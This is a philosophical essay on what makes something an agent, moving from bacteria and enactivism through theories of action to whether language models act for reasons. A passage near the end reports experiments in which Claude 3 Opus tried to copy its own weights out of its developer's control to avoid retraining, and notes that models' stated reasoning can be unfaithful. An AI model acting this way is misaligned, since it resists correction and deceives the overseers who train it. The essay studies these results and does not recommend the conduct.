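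In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) define meaning as relevance to a being's needs and goals. They distinguish it from information, which they treat as a statistical correlation between the states of two systems. An alarm's state can correlate with smoke whether or not a fire would matter to the alarm. They think this distinction also explains why flexible behaviour is so hard to engineer. A program that plans from an internal model has to determine which of its many stored facts are relevant to its situation, and it can't check them all. They argue that a living thing doesn't need to make this search because its needs already structure what it perceives.

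Meaning in this sense is relevance, as when sugar is relevant to a hungry animal. A shout of "Fire!" has meaning in a somewhat different sense, because it can be true or false. Enactivists therefore need to show that this second kind of meaning starts with relevance, and they usually begin with bacteria.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it facing in a random direction. Receptors in its membrane respond to sugar outside the cell and start a chain of reactions inside. The cell tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away from it, and it drifts towards higher concentrations.

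The cell uses energy from the sugar to rebuild its membrane, its receptors and the filaments that propel it, and these parts help it reach more sugar. Kiverstein and colleagues call this organisation autonomous because each process in the network enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. It is also precarious, because the processes would break down without each other. The cell must also be adaptive, which means that it regulates its interactions with its surroundings to avoid conditions that would destroy it. A thermostat also uses feedback, but its work doesn't produce its metal strip or the furnace, and a freezing room doesn't harm it.

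Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, add that the cell's response to the same sugar varies with its metabolic state. On their account, the sugar means something good to the bacterium because swimming towards it helped its ancestors survive. *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. If Potter and Mitchell are right, swimming towards these chemicals is a very simple kind of mistake, and it brings the bacterium a little closer to meaning in the ordinary sense.

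### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complained that most definitions of an agent rely on words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They proposed three conditions instead.

The individuality condition requires an agent to establish for itself what belongs to it and what doesn't. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody uses them together. Gravity holds a planetary system together, and hooks hold a clock together, but people still decide what counts as part of each. Barandiaran and colleagues say the same of most robots. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another, and so on without end, so some individuals must mark themselves off. This is a good argument that such individuals exist, but it doesn't show that only they can act, because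 a thing whose boundaries people drew might still do something.

The asymmetry condition requires an agent to be an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. A cell that pumps ions out through its membrane meets this condition, while a cell that swells until it bursts only undergoes something. Barandiaran and colleagues require that the system as a whole change how its surroundings affect it, as a soaring bird does when it tilts a wing. They do not require the system to supply the energy, because a soaring bird draws it from the air. They also do not think it is enough for changes in the system to precede and predict changes in its surroundings.

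The **normativity** condition requires an agent to regulate its activity according to norms, so that it can succeed or fail. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but she doesn't regulate it by any norm. The asymmetry condition may already exclude the tremor, since a local mechanism drives it rather than the person as a whole.

A system that meets these conditions produces itself and helps to sustain itself by adjusting how it interacts with its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues think even a very simple protocell could meet them, and they explicitly do not restrict agency to living organisms. According to Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, agents differ causally from the rest of nature because actions replace events, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. A cup of tea cools until it reaches equilibrium with the room, whereas a bacterium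 must stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings to remain alive.

### Eight criteria for the whole organism as a cause

Potter and Mitchell ask whether an organism causes what it does, or whether something else always does the causal work. Their eight criteria are easiest to follow as answers to four rival candidates:

- **The surroundings.** An agent must stay out of equilibrium with its environment behind a physical boundary (thermodynamic autonomy), last long enough to have effects (persistence) and generate activity of its own (endogenous activity). In the human brain, for example, activity specific to a task typically amounts to only 1–2% of the background activity in the relevant areas.
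- **A single part.** The parts must influence each other so much that no part or pathway settles by itself what the organism does (holistic integration).
- **The smallest physical components.** Physics must leave more than one outcome open (low-level indeterminacy), different arrangements of the components must have the same effect (multiple realisability), and past selection or learning must explain why those patterns have that effect (historicity).
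- **Beliefs and desires.** These must belong to the whole agent and matter for its success, so that the agent isn't merely the place where they occur (agent-level normativity).

Potter and Mitchell use multiple realisability to answer the exclusion problem, much as Jackson and Pettit did. A neuron fires if enough signals reach it within a short time, and their exact timing usually makes no difference, so Potter and Mitchell attribute the effect to the pattern rather than to its physical details. Their answer, like Jackson and Pettit's, also applies to machines. A memory chip treats a range of voltages as a 1, and software runs correctly at any voltage in that range.

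Indeterminacy is harder to justify as a requirement. If physicists discovered that the world was deterministic, it would be strange to conclude that swimming bacteria had never acted. Historicity draws on the distinction between triggering and structuring causes, but Potter and Mitchell accept a history of natural selection as well as one of learning. A dog born with a tendency to bolt from alarmed shouts can therefore be acting when it bolts, though Dretske would deny it. A trained neural network also has a history that explains its responses, and its parts influence each other heavily. So the criteria that best exclude present machines are maintaining a body and having something at stake as a whole.

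The two lists also give different results for Swampman, Davidson's accidental copy of a living adult. His cells repair themselves and his lungs take in air, so he seems to meet all three of the 2009 conditions from his first moment. But he has no history of selection or learning, so he would do badly on historicity. The organisational version of the view therefore avoids the most awkward result of Dretske's theory.

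### Peirce and the beginning of signs

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had drawn a related distinction a century earlier. In a two-term action, one thing affects another, as when a gust slams a door. A three-term action involves a sign, the object it stands for, and an interpretant, which is Peirce's term for an interpretation of the sign as standing for that object. When the person hears the shout, the shout is the sign, the fire is the object, and her thought that there is a fire is the interpretant.

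Nöth (2008), in *Sign machines in the framework of Semiotics Unbounded*, connects the difference between two-term and three-term action with Peirce's account of causes. Two-term action works by what Peirce called efficient causes, which compel a particular effect. Three-term action needs a final cause, such as a purpose, which fixes only the general character of the result and leaves the means open. For example, a person whose purpose is to get to safety can use the stairs or a window. When a thermometer controls heating and cooling apparatus, Peirce considered this "automatic regulation" rather than the action of a sign.

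Biosemioticians, who study signs in living things, hold that three-term action begins with life. Their best-known principle, from Thomas Sebeok, is that sign processes occur in all living things and nowhere else. On this view, sugar is a sign of food even for a bacterium. Peirce's writings give the view uncertain support, because he also wrote that sign processes occur in crystals and throughout the physical world, and scholars disagree about how to interpret this. Nöth prefers a gradual transition from matter to mind. He thinks a machine whose input fully determines its output achieves only "quasi-semiosis", an imitation of sign action, but he finds rudiments of genuine sign action in machines that learn and correct themselves.

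### Whether simple organisms need signs at all

*Genuine Triadicity in Computation, Cognition and Consciousness* (Lidov, 2019) accepts Peirce's three-term relation but denies that simple organisms exhibit it. One example is a cockroach that seems to recognise danger when somebody swings a newspaper at it. According to Lidov, the newspaper pushes air against tiny hairs on the insect's underside, the hairs excite nerve cells, and those cells directly excite the leg muscles. Each step is a two-term relation, so the explanation doesn't need an interpretation. Lidov proposes that a theory of data, covering inputs, outputs, storage and conditions, is enough for such cases. A calculator that shows 7 after someone enters 3 + 4 has produced an output, but it hasn't interpreted 7 as a sum.

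Lidov treats *E. coli* in the same way, as an "enriched thermostat". One part, like a needle, follows the current sugar concentration, while another, like a movable frame, follows the needle more slowly. The cell responds to the gap between them. Suppose the concentration jumps from 10 to 20 and stays there, and the frame closes half the gap at each step. The gap starts at 10, then shrinks to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The cell therefore responds to a rise in sugar but soon stops responding to a steady level, however high.

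Lidov concludes that the bacterium doesn't compare the present with the past. His own model gives reason to doubt this, because the frame's position depends on earlier concentrations and so stores a trace of them. But he is right that a stored trace need not be a sign of anything to the cell. The biosemiotician Kalevi Kull appeals to evolution, since chemistry alone doesn't explain why a molecule outside a cell should be linked to a particular reaction inside it. Lidov answers that an eroded rock also shows the effects of its past. The comparison is unfair to Kull, because selection preserved the cell's link for its benefit to cells, and no such process preserved the rock's shape. Still, having a function doesn't make the link an interpretation.

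Lidov also objects that equating life with sign processes rests on definitions, not evidence, though he admits that his own position rests on definitions too. No experiment on bacteria could settle such a dispute, since both sides can accept every fact about the receptors and filaments.

The philosopher Fermín Fulda argues that bacteria can be agents without cognition. The assumption that agency requires cognition, he says, forces people to treat bacteria as either automata or thinkers. In his view they are neither, because they adjust too well to what their surroundings offer to be automata but lack the open-ended responsiveness of thinkers. If he is right, a bacterium can act without understanding anything, and agency does not require responding to meaning, at least if "meaning" covers more than relevance to survival.

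### Verdicts on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models are not autonomous agents, judging them by the three conditions. In their view, a model fails the individuality condition because its activity doesn't produce the model or even directly affect it. It fails normativity because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails asymmetry because it is not the origin and lasting source of its interactions.

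The program that runs the building illustrates the first of these judgements. When it opens an exit, the text record changes but the numbers inside the model do not. During reinforcement learning, however, a model's outputs do lead to changes in those numbers, so it is too strong to say that a model's activity never directly affects it. Barandiaran and Almendros can still answer that a separate training program makes the changes and that none of this activity builds or repairs the machine. They are rightly more cautious about asymmetry, since a program in a loop can continue for a long time after a single request.

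Barandiaran and Almendros regard language models as more than statistical curiosities. They describe ChatGPT as an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", which has no purposes itself but can carry out tasks that have a purposeful structure. On their account, people can have genuine conversations with it. They also argue that a person and a model together can produce "midtended" agency, in which the technology comes closer to the forming of intentions than any earlier tool did. An example may be someone who begins a message, sees a suggested ending and adopts it as what she wanted to say. Because this agency involves the person, it does not make the model an agent by itself.

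In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They adopt Floridi and Sanders's three conditions but interpret them much more strictly. They contrast a bacterium, which continuously adjusts to its environment to survive, with AI systems that pursue objectives someone else has set. They add that models such as ChatGPT do not learn from experience in real time and cannot change their own behaviour.

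Formosa and colleagues overstate this last point. The building's program could adjust to the news of Friday's play without retraining. A bacterium is also rigid in many ways; for example, it never stops seeking sugar by choice. The argument therefore depends mainly on where the goals come from. Formosa and colleagues allow that future artificial systems might have basic agency without consciousness, as bacteria apparently do, and they do not think only living or conscious things could ever have goals.

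### Given goals and goals of one's own

The obvious objection is that bacteria didn't choose their goals either. Dennett raised the same difficulty about meaning with his hibernation robot. If natural selection gave organisms the purpose of persisting, as Potter and Mitchell say, it is unclear why a goal that an engineer gave a robot can't be the robot's own.

Enactivists can reply that a goal is a system's own because of how the system is organised now, not because of where the goal came from. A bacterium that keeps failing to find food ceases to exist, so its present organisation sets the standard for its success. If a delivery robot keeps going to the wrong address, the company loses customers but the robot is no worse off. This reply is better than an appeal to evolution, and it explains why the temperature a householder chooses does not matter to the thermostat.

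People often act against their own survival. A hunger striker refuses food, and a parent may run back into a burning building for a child. If every norm came from the body's need to maintain itself, these acts would be failures of agency, yet they look like some of its clearest cases. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that human concerns go far beyond staying alive and that many come from social life. They also describe a second kind of autonomy, called sensorimotor autonomy, in which a pattern of perceiving and moving sustains itself. A habit of walking, for instance, keeps itself going because each walk makes the next more likely.

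If a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour can supply norms, the view can count a hunger striker as an agent, since her political commitments may sustain themselves at her body's expense. The case against machine agency is also weaker, because a system may not need a metabolism to have norms.

### Building a machine that maintains itself

Some enactivists have drawn this conclusion and hope to build artificial agents. Kiverstein and colleagues start from two design principles that Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed in 2009: the machine should generate and sustain its own identity under precarious conditions, and it should regulate its interactions to remain viable. Engineers have found it hard to build a machine that physically produces itself, so Ezequiel Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that they aim for robots whose patterns of movement and perception sustain themselves.

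A robot that finds its own charger is not yet self-maintaining in this sense, because its motors and circuits remain when its battery runs flat, and somebody can recharge it next year. A starved *E. coli* cell, by contrast, decays. But some other bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no metabolism and then revive, so precariousness seems to come in degrees even among living things. Potter and Mitchell say the same of their criteria generally.

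Kiverstein and colleagues hope that the free energy principle will help engineers to model self-maintenance. In this mathematical framework, organisms keep themselves within their expected states by minimising free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly a system's model predicts what it senses. The framework alone cannot identify agents, because it also applies to pendulums and the governors of steam engines. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore look for systems that choose actions by the free energy they can expect in future. Researchers have simulated a bacterium that learns to climb a chemical gradient in this way. Critics object that the mathematics assumes a symmetrical relation between a system and its surroundings, which would leave out the asymmetry that agency needs. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too soon to decide, and acknowledge that the models they have in mind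 have not yet been built.

The simulated bacterium has nothing to lose, because the computer keeps running whether or not the bacterium finds food. Adding an instruction to survive would not change this. If somebody told the building's program to protect its own files, it might do so skilfully, but its continued existence would be one more goal in its instructions. The case would be different if the program earned the money for its own computing, repaired its own software and hardware, and stopped existing when it failed to do so. Its processes would then depend on each other much as a cell's do. People would still supply the electricity and spare parts, but organisms also live on what others produce, and the three conditions of 2009 do not require an agent to consist of cells.

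## Acting for reasons and answering for what one does

A person can understand a message and respond to its meaning without acting. Suppose a man answers the telephone, hears that his daughter has died, and faints. He faints because of what the message means. He would also have fainted if the caller had told him in another language he knows or had written him a letter, and he would not have fainted if the same voice had said just as loudly that she had passed an exam. But fainting is something that happens to him, as it might if he had lost a lot of blood, rather than something he does. A being that could respond to meaning only in this way, by fainting, blushing or trembling, would hardly be an agent, so responding to meaning is not sufficient for agency.

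A person who leaves a building when someone shouts "Fire!" responds to the meaning of the shout. She also leaves for a reason, since she believes there is a fire and takes that to count in favour of leaving. Many philosophers think that leaving for a reason makes her leaving an act, and some add that an agent must be able to give her reason and answer for what she did.

### Reasons as causes

Davidson gave the best-known version of this idea in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained an action by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and argued that these must also cause the action. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and know that Gus sells it, so he has two reasons to go. If he went only for the haircut, something must distinguish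 the reason he acted on from the one he merely had. Davidson's answer was that only the desire for a haircut caused him to go.

Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to distinguish the reason a person acted on from other reasons she had. One proposal is to consider what she would have done if things had been different. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. Experimenters can test a machine in the same way, whether or not reasons are causes.

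Davidson's theory gives the right result for the fainting man, who had no desire that fainting would satisfy. But Davidson described a case that it does not handle. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he would be if he loosened his hold. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen. They give him a reason to let go and cause him to let go, but he does not do it intentionally. The philosopher Bill Brewer says that in this case the reason-giving relation is "causally irrelevant". Any equally horrible thought might have loosened the climber's hands, whether or not letting go would get him what he wanted.

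### Guidance, and a spider

One way to repair the theory is to require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier or if he had noticed a safety latch at his hips. In 1978 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued for a more thorough change, holding that nothing that merely precedes a movement can make it an act and that the agent must guide the movement while it is happening. The person leaving the building guides her movement, since she will turn back if she meets smoke on the stairs. An agent can guide a movement without constantly correcting it. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be content with its course and touch nothing, but he is still guiding it if he is ready to step in when it swerves.

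Frankfurt thought that much simpler creatures guide their movements too. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and the movements have a purpose for the spider. If somebody moved its legs by pulling strings, the same movements would merely happen to it. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* presents the spider as an objection to Davidson, who tied action to intentions and reasons, but also raises the question of whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions. If they have some, Davidson's theory may survive. In either case, the spider acts without receiving a message, so acting does not require responding to one.

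Guidance closely resembles negative feedback, such as a thermostat turning on the heat when the room cools. Frankfurt addressed similar cases in people by distinguishing what a person guides from what a mechanism in her guides. When the light fades, her pupils widen, which serves a purpose, but the mechanism guides the widening and she does not. This distinction is plausible for people, whom we already regard as agents. It is harder to apply to a machine, because we would first have to know whether the machine itself can guide anything or only its mechanisms can.

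In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) uses the example of a computer with states like beliefs and desires to illustrate the difficulty. In certain conditions there is an 80% chance that the computer suppresses a desire its designer gave it, and a 20% chance that the desire guides what it does. The designer does not settle which happens, but it is not clear that the computer does either, since it may be only a "site" of causal processes. O'Brien notes that critics make the same complaint about causal theories of human action, in which one event causes another and the agent seems to disappear. Defenders reply that the beliefs and desires are the agent's own, and that they guide her movements as these unfold. If this reply works for people, it could also work for a computer whose states were rich enough.

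*The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that existing versions of the guidance theory have problems. It recommends the approach of the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, who treated actions and mere movements as different in kind from the start.

### The question "Why?"

Anscombe argued in 1957 that a person acts intentionally if a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to what she is doing. The question asks for her reason, and she can reject it by saying that she didn't realize she was doing that. A man working a pump handle can say why he is pumping water, but he may not have noticed that he is also tapping out a rhythm with the handle. If so, his movement is intentional as pumping but not as tapping. A man who faints on hearing some news can also explain why he fainted, but the news caused his fainting and did not count in favour of it.

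Anscombe added that an agent knows what she is doing without observing herself. The person on the stairs knows she is leaving without watching her legs and inferring it, whereas the fainting man finds out what happened when he wakes up on the floor.

Davidson objected that a man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies may doubt that all ten will be legible, yet he makes them intentionally if he succeeds. Anscombe's defenders distinguish two versions of the case. If he can check the copies and make more to replace any that are illegible, he knows that he is making ten, even if he does not know that this attempt will produce them. If he has only one attempt, success may be too much of an accident to count as intentional.

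The philosopher John Schwenkler gives a case that is harder to answer. A man fills a cistern in order to poison the people in a house. He knows that several of the cisterns he is filling are broken, but not which ones. This one happens to be intact, so he is filling it intentionally, although he cannot know that he is. Davidson's weaker condition is consistent with such cases, because it requires only that an agent know what she is doing under at least one description, such as working a pump.

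Unlike the dog, the program that runs the building can answer the question "Why?" If asked why it opened the exits, it will probably write that someone shouted "Fire!" But it may be getting this from the text record, which contains both the shout and the command. If an engineer gave the same record to a different model, and that model explained equally well why the exits opened, the program's answer would be no evidence of the special knowledge that Anscombe had in mind.

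### Rust, parrots and commitments

The philosopher Robert Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, places such questions within a wider practice of giving and asking for reasons. His *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation* begins with things that respond reliably to their surroundings. Iron rusts in some environments and not in others, so in a sense it sorts them into two kinds. Thermostats and land mines also sort things in this sense. One could train a parrot to produce the noise "That's red" on exactly the occasions when a human observer would say that something is red.

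According to Brandom, the observer differs from the parrot because she knows what follows from her claim and what it follows from. She treats red as implying coloured, as following from scarlet and as ruling out green. She also commits herself to the claim, so that others can rely on it or ask her to justify it. The parrot does none of this, and its noise means nothing to it. Real parrots may be capable of more than the one in Brandom's example. Irene Pepperberg trained a grey parrot called Alex for thirty years, and reported that he had learned labels for seven colours and for the category of colour.

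Brandom (2018) describes understanding an utterance as knowing what the speaker is committed to, what would entitle him to that commitment and what is incompatible with it. Someone who understands "Fire!" knows that the speaker was wrong if there was only steam, and that the claim is incompatible with the building being safe.

She can also decline to make a claim that she feels inclined to make. In a story that Brandom takes from Sellars, John sells ties. After electric lights are installed in his shop, he keeps calling ties green that turn out to be blue in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green", which expresses his inclination to call the tie green without committing him to the claim that it is. Similarly, a person in a theatre can say that it sounded like a warning and stay in her seat.

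The building's program can write the same sentence and leave the doors locked. It can also write that a fire on the east stairs means no one can leave that way, and withdraw this when it learns that the smoke was steam. Its grasp of what follows from what may have gaps, but it is very different from the parrot's. Brandom does not seem to think that only living things can meet this part of the standard. In another paper, he finds it more promising to explain states such as belief by their role in a larger system than to explain pains or sensations that way. Whether a program can also commit itself is more controversial, and Keshet denies that language models can.

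### A program that looks ahead

A system that cannot talk might still act for reasons. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Some also use a model of their environment to search through the outcomes of possible actions, and Butlin claims that these systems are capable of a form of agency that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

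Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller has to get 100 people out of a burning building. It can open a wide west exit or a narrow east one, but not both, because the draught would spread the smoke. It can then announce the way out or stay silent. Its model predicts how many people will escape in each case:

| First step | Second step | If the west stairs are clear | If they are blocked |
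|---|---|---|---|
| Open west exit | Announce it | 95 | 10 |
| Open west exit | Stay silent | 60 | 5 |
| Open east exit | Announce it | 40 | 40 |
| Open east exit | Stay silent | 30 | 30 |

Each row is one branch of a search tree. The controller follows every branch to its end, keeps the better second step for each exit, then compares the exits. Making the announcement is always better than staying silent. If the model gives the west stairs a 0.9 chance of being clear, opening the west exit should save 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 10 = 86.5 people on average, against 40 for the east exit. If a smoke sensor lowers that chance to 0.2 before the controller has opened either exit, the figure for the west exit falls to 27, and the controller opens the east exit. The controller switches to the east exit when the chance falls below about 0.35.

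A learner that stored only one value for each action, like the controller that learned to open the damper, would keep opening the west exit until bad results had lowered that action's value. The searching controller can change course at once, because its choice depends on where each action leads and how good the result would be. The climber's case lacked this dependence, since the fact that letting go would serve his purpose had no influence on his hands. So there is a good argument for Butlin's claim, at least if any consideration that favours an action given the system's goals counts as a reason.

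*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and claims that the essential property of all agents, natural and artificial, is the ability to model the outcomes of their possible actions. This criterion would exclude the spider if it walks without such a model, which is a reason to prefer Butlin's distinction between minimal agency and action for reasons.

Two of O'Brien's cases suggest what the controller still lacks. A cat stalking a pigeon notices a large dog, becomes afraid and retreats. O'Brien supposes that the cat neither judges that going on would be a mistake nor compares its options. A hungry child reaches for an apple, sees a friend frown, and stops because she thinks it would be wrong to take what belongs to her friend. The controller goes beyond the cat in comparing options, but it lacks the child's sense of being open to criticism. An engineer could make it leave other people's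 apples alone by subtracting points for taking them, but it would have no way to judge whether the scoring was right.

If acting for a reason requires thinking of something *as* a reason, neither the controller nor the cat acts for a reason. But O'Brien gives grounds for counting both the cat and the child as intentional agents, and for treating agents that recognize reasons as a narrower group of intentional agents.

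### Responding to reasons without starting anything

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility connects agents with reasons differently. An agent is weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least some alternative situation, the mechanism that produces her behaviour would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and she would act on it. The person who leaves the building qualifies if she would have stayed if she had learned that an actor had shouted. The fainting man does not qualify if he would have fainted whatever reason he had to stay on his feet, even at the edge of a railway platform.

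Whether a thermostat is reasons-responsive depends on what counts as recognising a reason. A warm room is a sufficient reason to stop heating it, and a thermostat does stop, so it qualifies if stopping is enough. The weak condition is also easy for a person to meet, since someone who would give up a murder only if his victim wore a green hat would meet it. Fischer and Ravizza's account of moral responsibility therefore requires more, including that the reasons a person recognises form an understandable pattern and that some of them be moral.

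In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that current language models already show some reasons-responsiveness. Developers want them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict, as they do for a person asked for an opinion on a friend's mediocre novel. Sekatskaya thinks no fixed rule can settle such cases, so a model has to weigh the aims against each other.

According to Sekatskaya, machines can have this capacity without being able to start actions unprompted. Every animal that can plan can also start actions unprompted, because animals had to find food and avoid predators long before any of them could think in complex ways. Language models developed in an environment of human text, and engineers build most of them to wait for requests. They can analyze in detail what to do and then do nothing. Sekatskaya concludes that the two capacities go together in animals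 because of how animals evolved, not because one requires the other.

This argument is persuasive, and it makes a chatbot's passivity a weak objection to its agency. The person who leaves the building is also prompted, by a shout. Someone who spoke only when spoken to would still be doing something when she answered.

Sekatskaya also asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons could not respond to its own. But one can follow somebody's reasons without sharing them. A detective may work out why a thief will return to a house without having any reason to steal from it herself. *Two ways of relating to (and acting for) reasons* argues that a full account of acting for reasons has to include the agent's relationship to them, as when she takes them to be her own. Tracking what its users want does not by itself show that a model has this relationship to any reasons.

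Behaviour that goes against the developers' wishes is better evidence. Sekatskaya cites experiments in which Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Claude 3 Opus information about new training that conflicted with its existing values. In one setting, the model tried to copy its own weights out of its developer's control 35–80% of the time, compared with 0.5% in baseline scenarios without this information. This difference is what we would expect if the model was responding to a reason. But it could also appear if the model was continuing a familiar story about a threatened machine, so the result does not establish that the reason was the model's own.

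### Whether the stated reason was the real one

Greenblatt and colleagues also read what the model wrote before answering, in a space it had been told nobody would read. It wrote that training might alter its values and that it did not want to lose core parts of itself. This seems to answer Anscombe's question directly, but the reason a model writes down may not be why it acted. In the same way, Larry's wish for cream soda would have made sense of his trip but was not why he went.

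AI researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. They can test this much as one would test why a person did something. An experimenter asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer but the model's written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

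Other experiments test whether models can report their own states. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes one in which Lindsey (2025) injected the internal pattern for a known concept into models and measured how this affected their reports about themselves. The models had some awareness of their internal states, but it was limited, highly unreliable and dependent on context. In other studies, models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that tendency when asked.

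Sekatskaya draws a more confident conclusion from work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found an internal workspace in Claude models that influences what they write. In some tests, the workspace contained concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model had produced any text, which suggested that the model had registered the situation as a test. Sekatskaya takes these findings to establish that something analogous to deliberation determines a model's output. If so, there is also reason to distrust what a model writes about its reasons, because important steps can take place without appearing in the text.

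People also give wrong accounts of why they did things. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that we understand our own actions through the same processes we use to understand other people's minds, only with more information about ourselves. If he is right, a person's answer to "Why?" is also an inference, so inferring its answers would not by itself disqualify a model as an agent. The model's answers would still be poor evidence of why it acted if its reasoning were unfaithful. An engineer would learn more about why the program opened the exits by varying the shout, the sensor readings and the instructions than by asking it.

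### Standing that others grant

Fenoglio argues that even perfectly accurate reports would not make a language model a full party to a conversation. Committing oneself means holding a position in a practice in which others can challenge what one says, penalize one for it and withdraw their trust. Fenoglio thinks people confer this standing on each other, rather than it being a capacity that something has by itself. Conversations between people and models are therefore asymmetric: only the people enforce standards of correctness and are accountable, and a model's output has practical standing only if they take it up. More powerful models would not change this, and no behavioural test could detect the missing standing.

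This describes present arrangements reasonably well. If the program announces that the east stairs are clear and somebody walks into smoke, people will hold its owner or developer to account. But someone can act without having standing with others. Even if a whole village refuses to listen to a stranger, she can still warn the villagers of a fire, and she does so for a reason. Fenoglio's argument therefore explains who must answer for an action better than it explains who performs it. It also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the standing they now lack.

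### Responsibility may require more than agency

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some writers use "artificial moral agent" in the undemanding sense that "agent" has in software engineering, so that questions of rights and responsibilities do not arise. It also describes James Moor's scale, which starts with machines whose use merely has ethical effects, such as robot jockeys. Next come systems with safety built in, such as autopilots, and then systems that calculate with ethical considerations. Full ethical agents, which can make ethical judgements and generally justify them, are only at the top.

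Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that a reinforcement learner could not be truly responsible, however sophisticated it was. A reward function, supplied by the designer or biology, fixes what such a system seeks for its own sake. If the function rewards cheese and not grapes, the learner will always go for the cheese unless it makes a mistake or does not know what its actions lead to. It also cannot learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. Likewise, a learner with a bad reward function cannot do good except through ignorance or by accident, and cannot learn to prefer doing good, so Sripada concludes that blaming it would be inappropriate.

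Sripada considers several ways a learner might escape the control of a fixed reward function. Giving it a larger world with more choices does not change the function, and adding randomness only makes the learner less predictable. If the learner could revise its reward function, it would need a higher-order function to guide the revision, and that function would be fixed. An instruction to do whatever morality requires would help only a learner lucky enough to start with it, because another learner might start with an instruction to do whatever its selfish interests require.

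The last suggestion is that learners with different aims might also converge, just as people with different beliefs eventually agree if they see enough evidence and nobody starts out completely certain. Sripada answers that a belief corresponds to the learner's estimate of an action's value, which experience changes, rather than to the reward function. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which beliefs improve, and evidence does not change that standard.

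Sripada allows that such systems can still act, and that a complex reinforcement learner can deliberate, plan and make choices. By the same argument, human beings are not truly responsible either if they too are reinforcement learners, which Sripada regards as an open empirical question.

The argument less clearly covers a language model in use. The reward function shaped the model during training, but the finished program does not have to use it, and Sekatskaya cites a concern among AI researchers that training can produce a system with a different objective from the one its designers specified. Such a system could knowingly do things that the reward function would have penalized. Sripada could reply that the system still did not choose the aims that training gave it. But people did not choose their first aims either, so the reply would depend on the older claim that people are responsible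 for an action only if they are responsible for the preferences behind it, which Sripada's argument was meant to avoid.

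## Agency as the best explanation of behaviour

The views so far base agency on a system's feedback, inner states, training, body or reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett began instead with an observer who wants to predict what the system will do.

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a thing's behaviour. From the physical stance, the observer uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, she relies on what it is for, as when she expects an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it should believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act in ways that would satisfy its wants if its beliefs were true. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously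 predictable" from the intentional stance.

Dennett argued that a purely physical description misses real patterns. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he ordered shares. But they would not see that he could have placed the same order with different movements and had the same effect on the market.

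When people hear a shout of "Fire!", one may take the stairs and another may climb out of a window. Their movements have little in common physically, but both people believe there is a fire and want to get out. Anyone who knows this can predict that the first person will try the window if smoke fills the stairs. A Martian who predicted their movements from physics alone could reach the same conclusion, but only by redoing the whole calculation with the smoke included.

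This is a good reason to think that beliefs and desires explain something that physics alone does not. It gives less support to Dennett's definition, under which anything predictable in this way has beliefs and desires.

### Usefulness as evidence

List thinks that many people will find the definition unsatisfactory because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. He proposes that a successful explanation from the intentional stance is evidence of agency, not what agency consists in. A driving licence is evidence that its owner can drive, but having the licence is not what being able to drive consists in. Similarly, the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity is real.

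Engineers can describe an AI system as an algorithm without mentioning its goals, but a biologist can also describe a person's body without mentioning her beliefs. For List, what matters is which level of description contains the causes that make a difference. A mental state makes a difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. A committee member's intention to vote yes makes a difference in this sense to whether she raises her arm, but the exact state of her neurons does not, because she would also have raised her arm if a few of them had fired slightly later.

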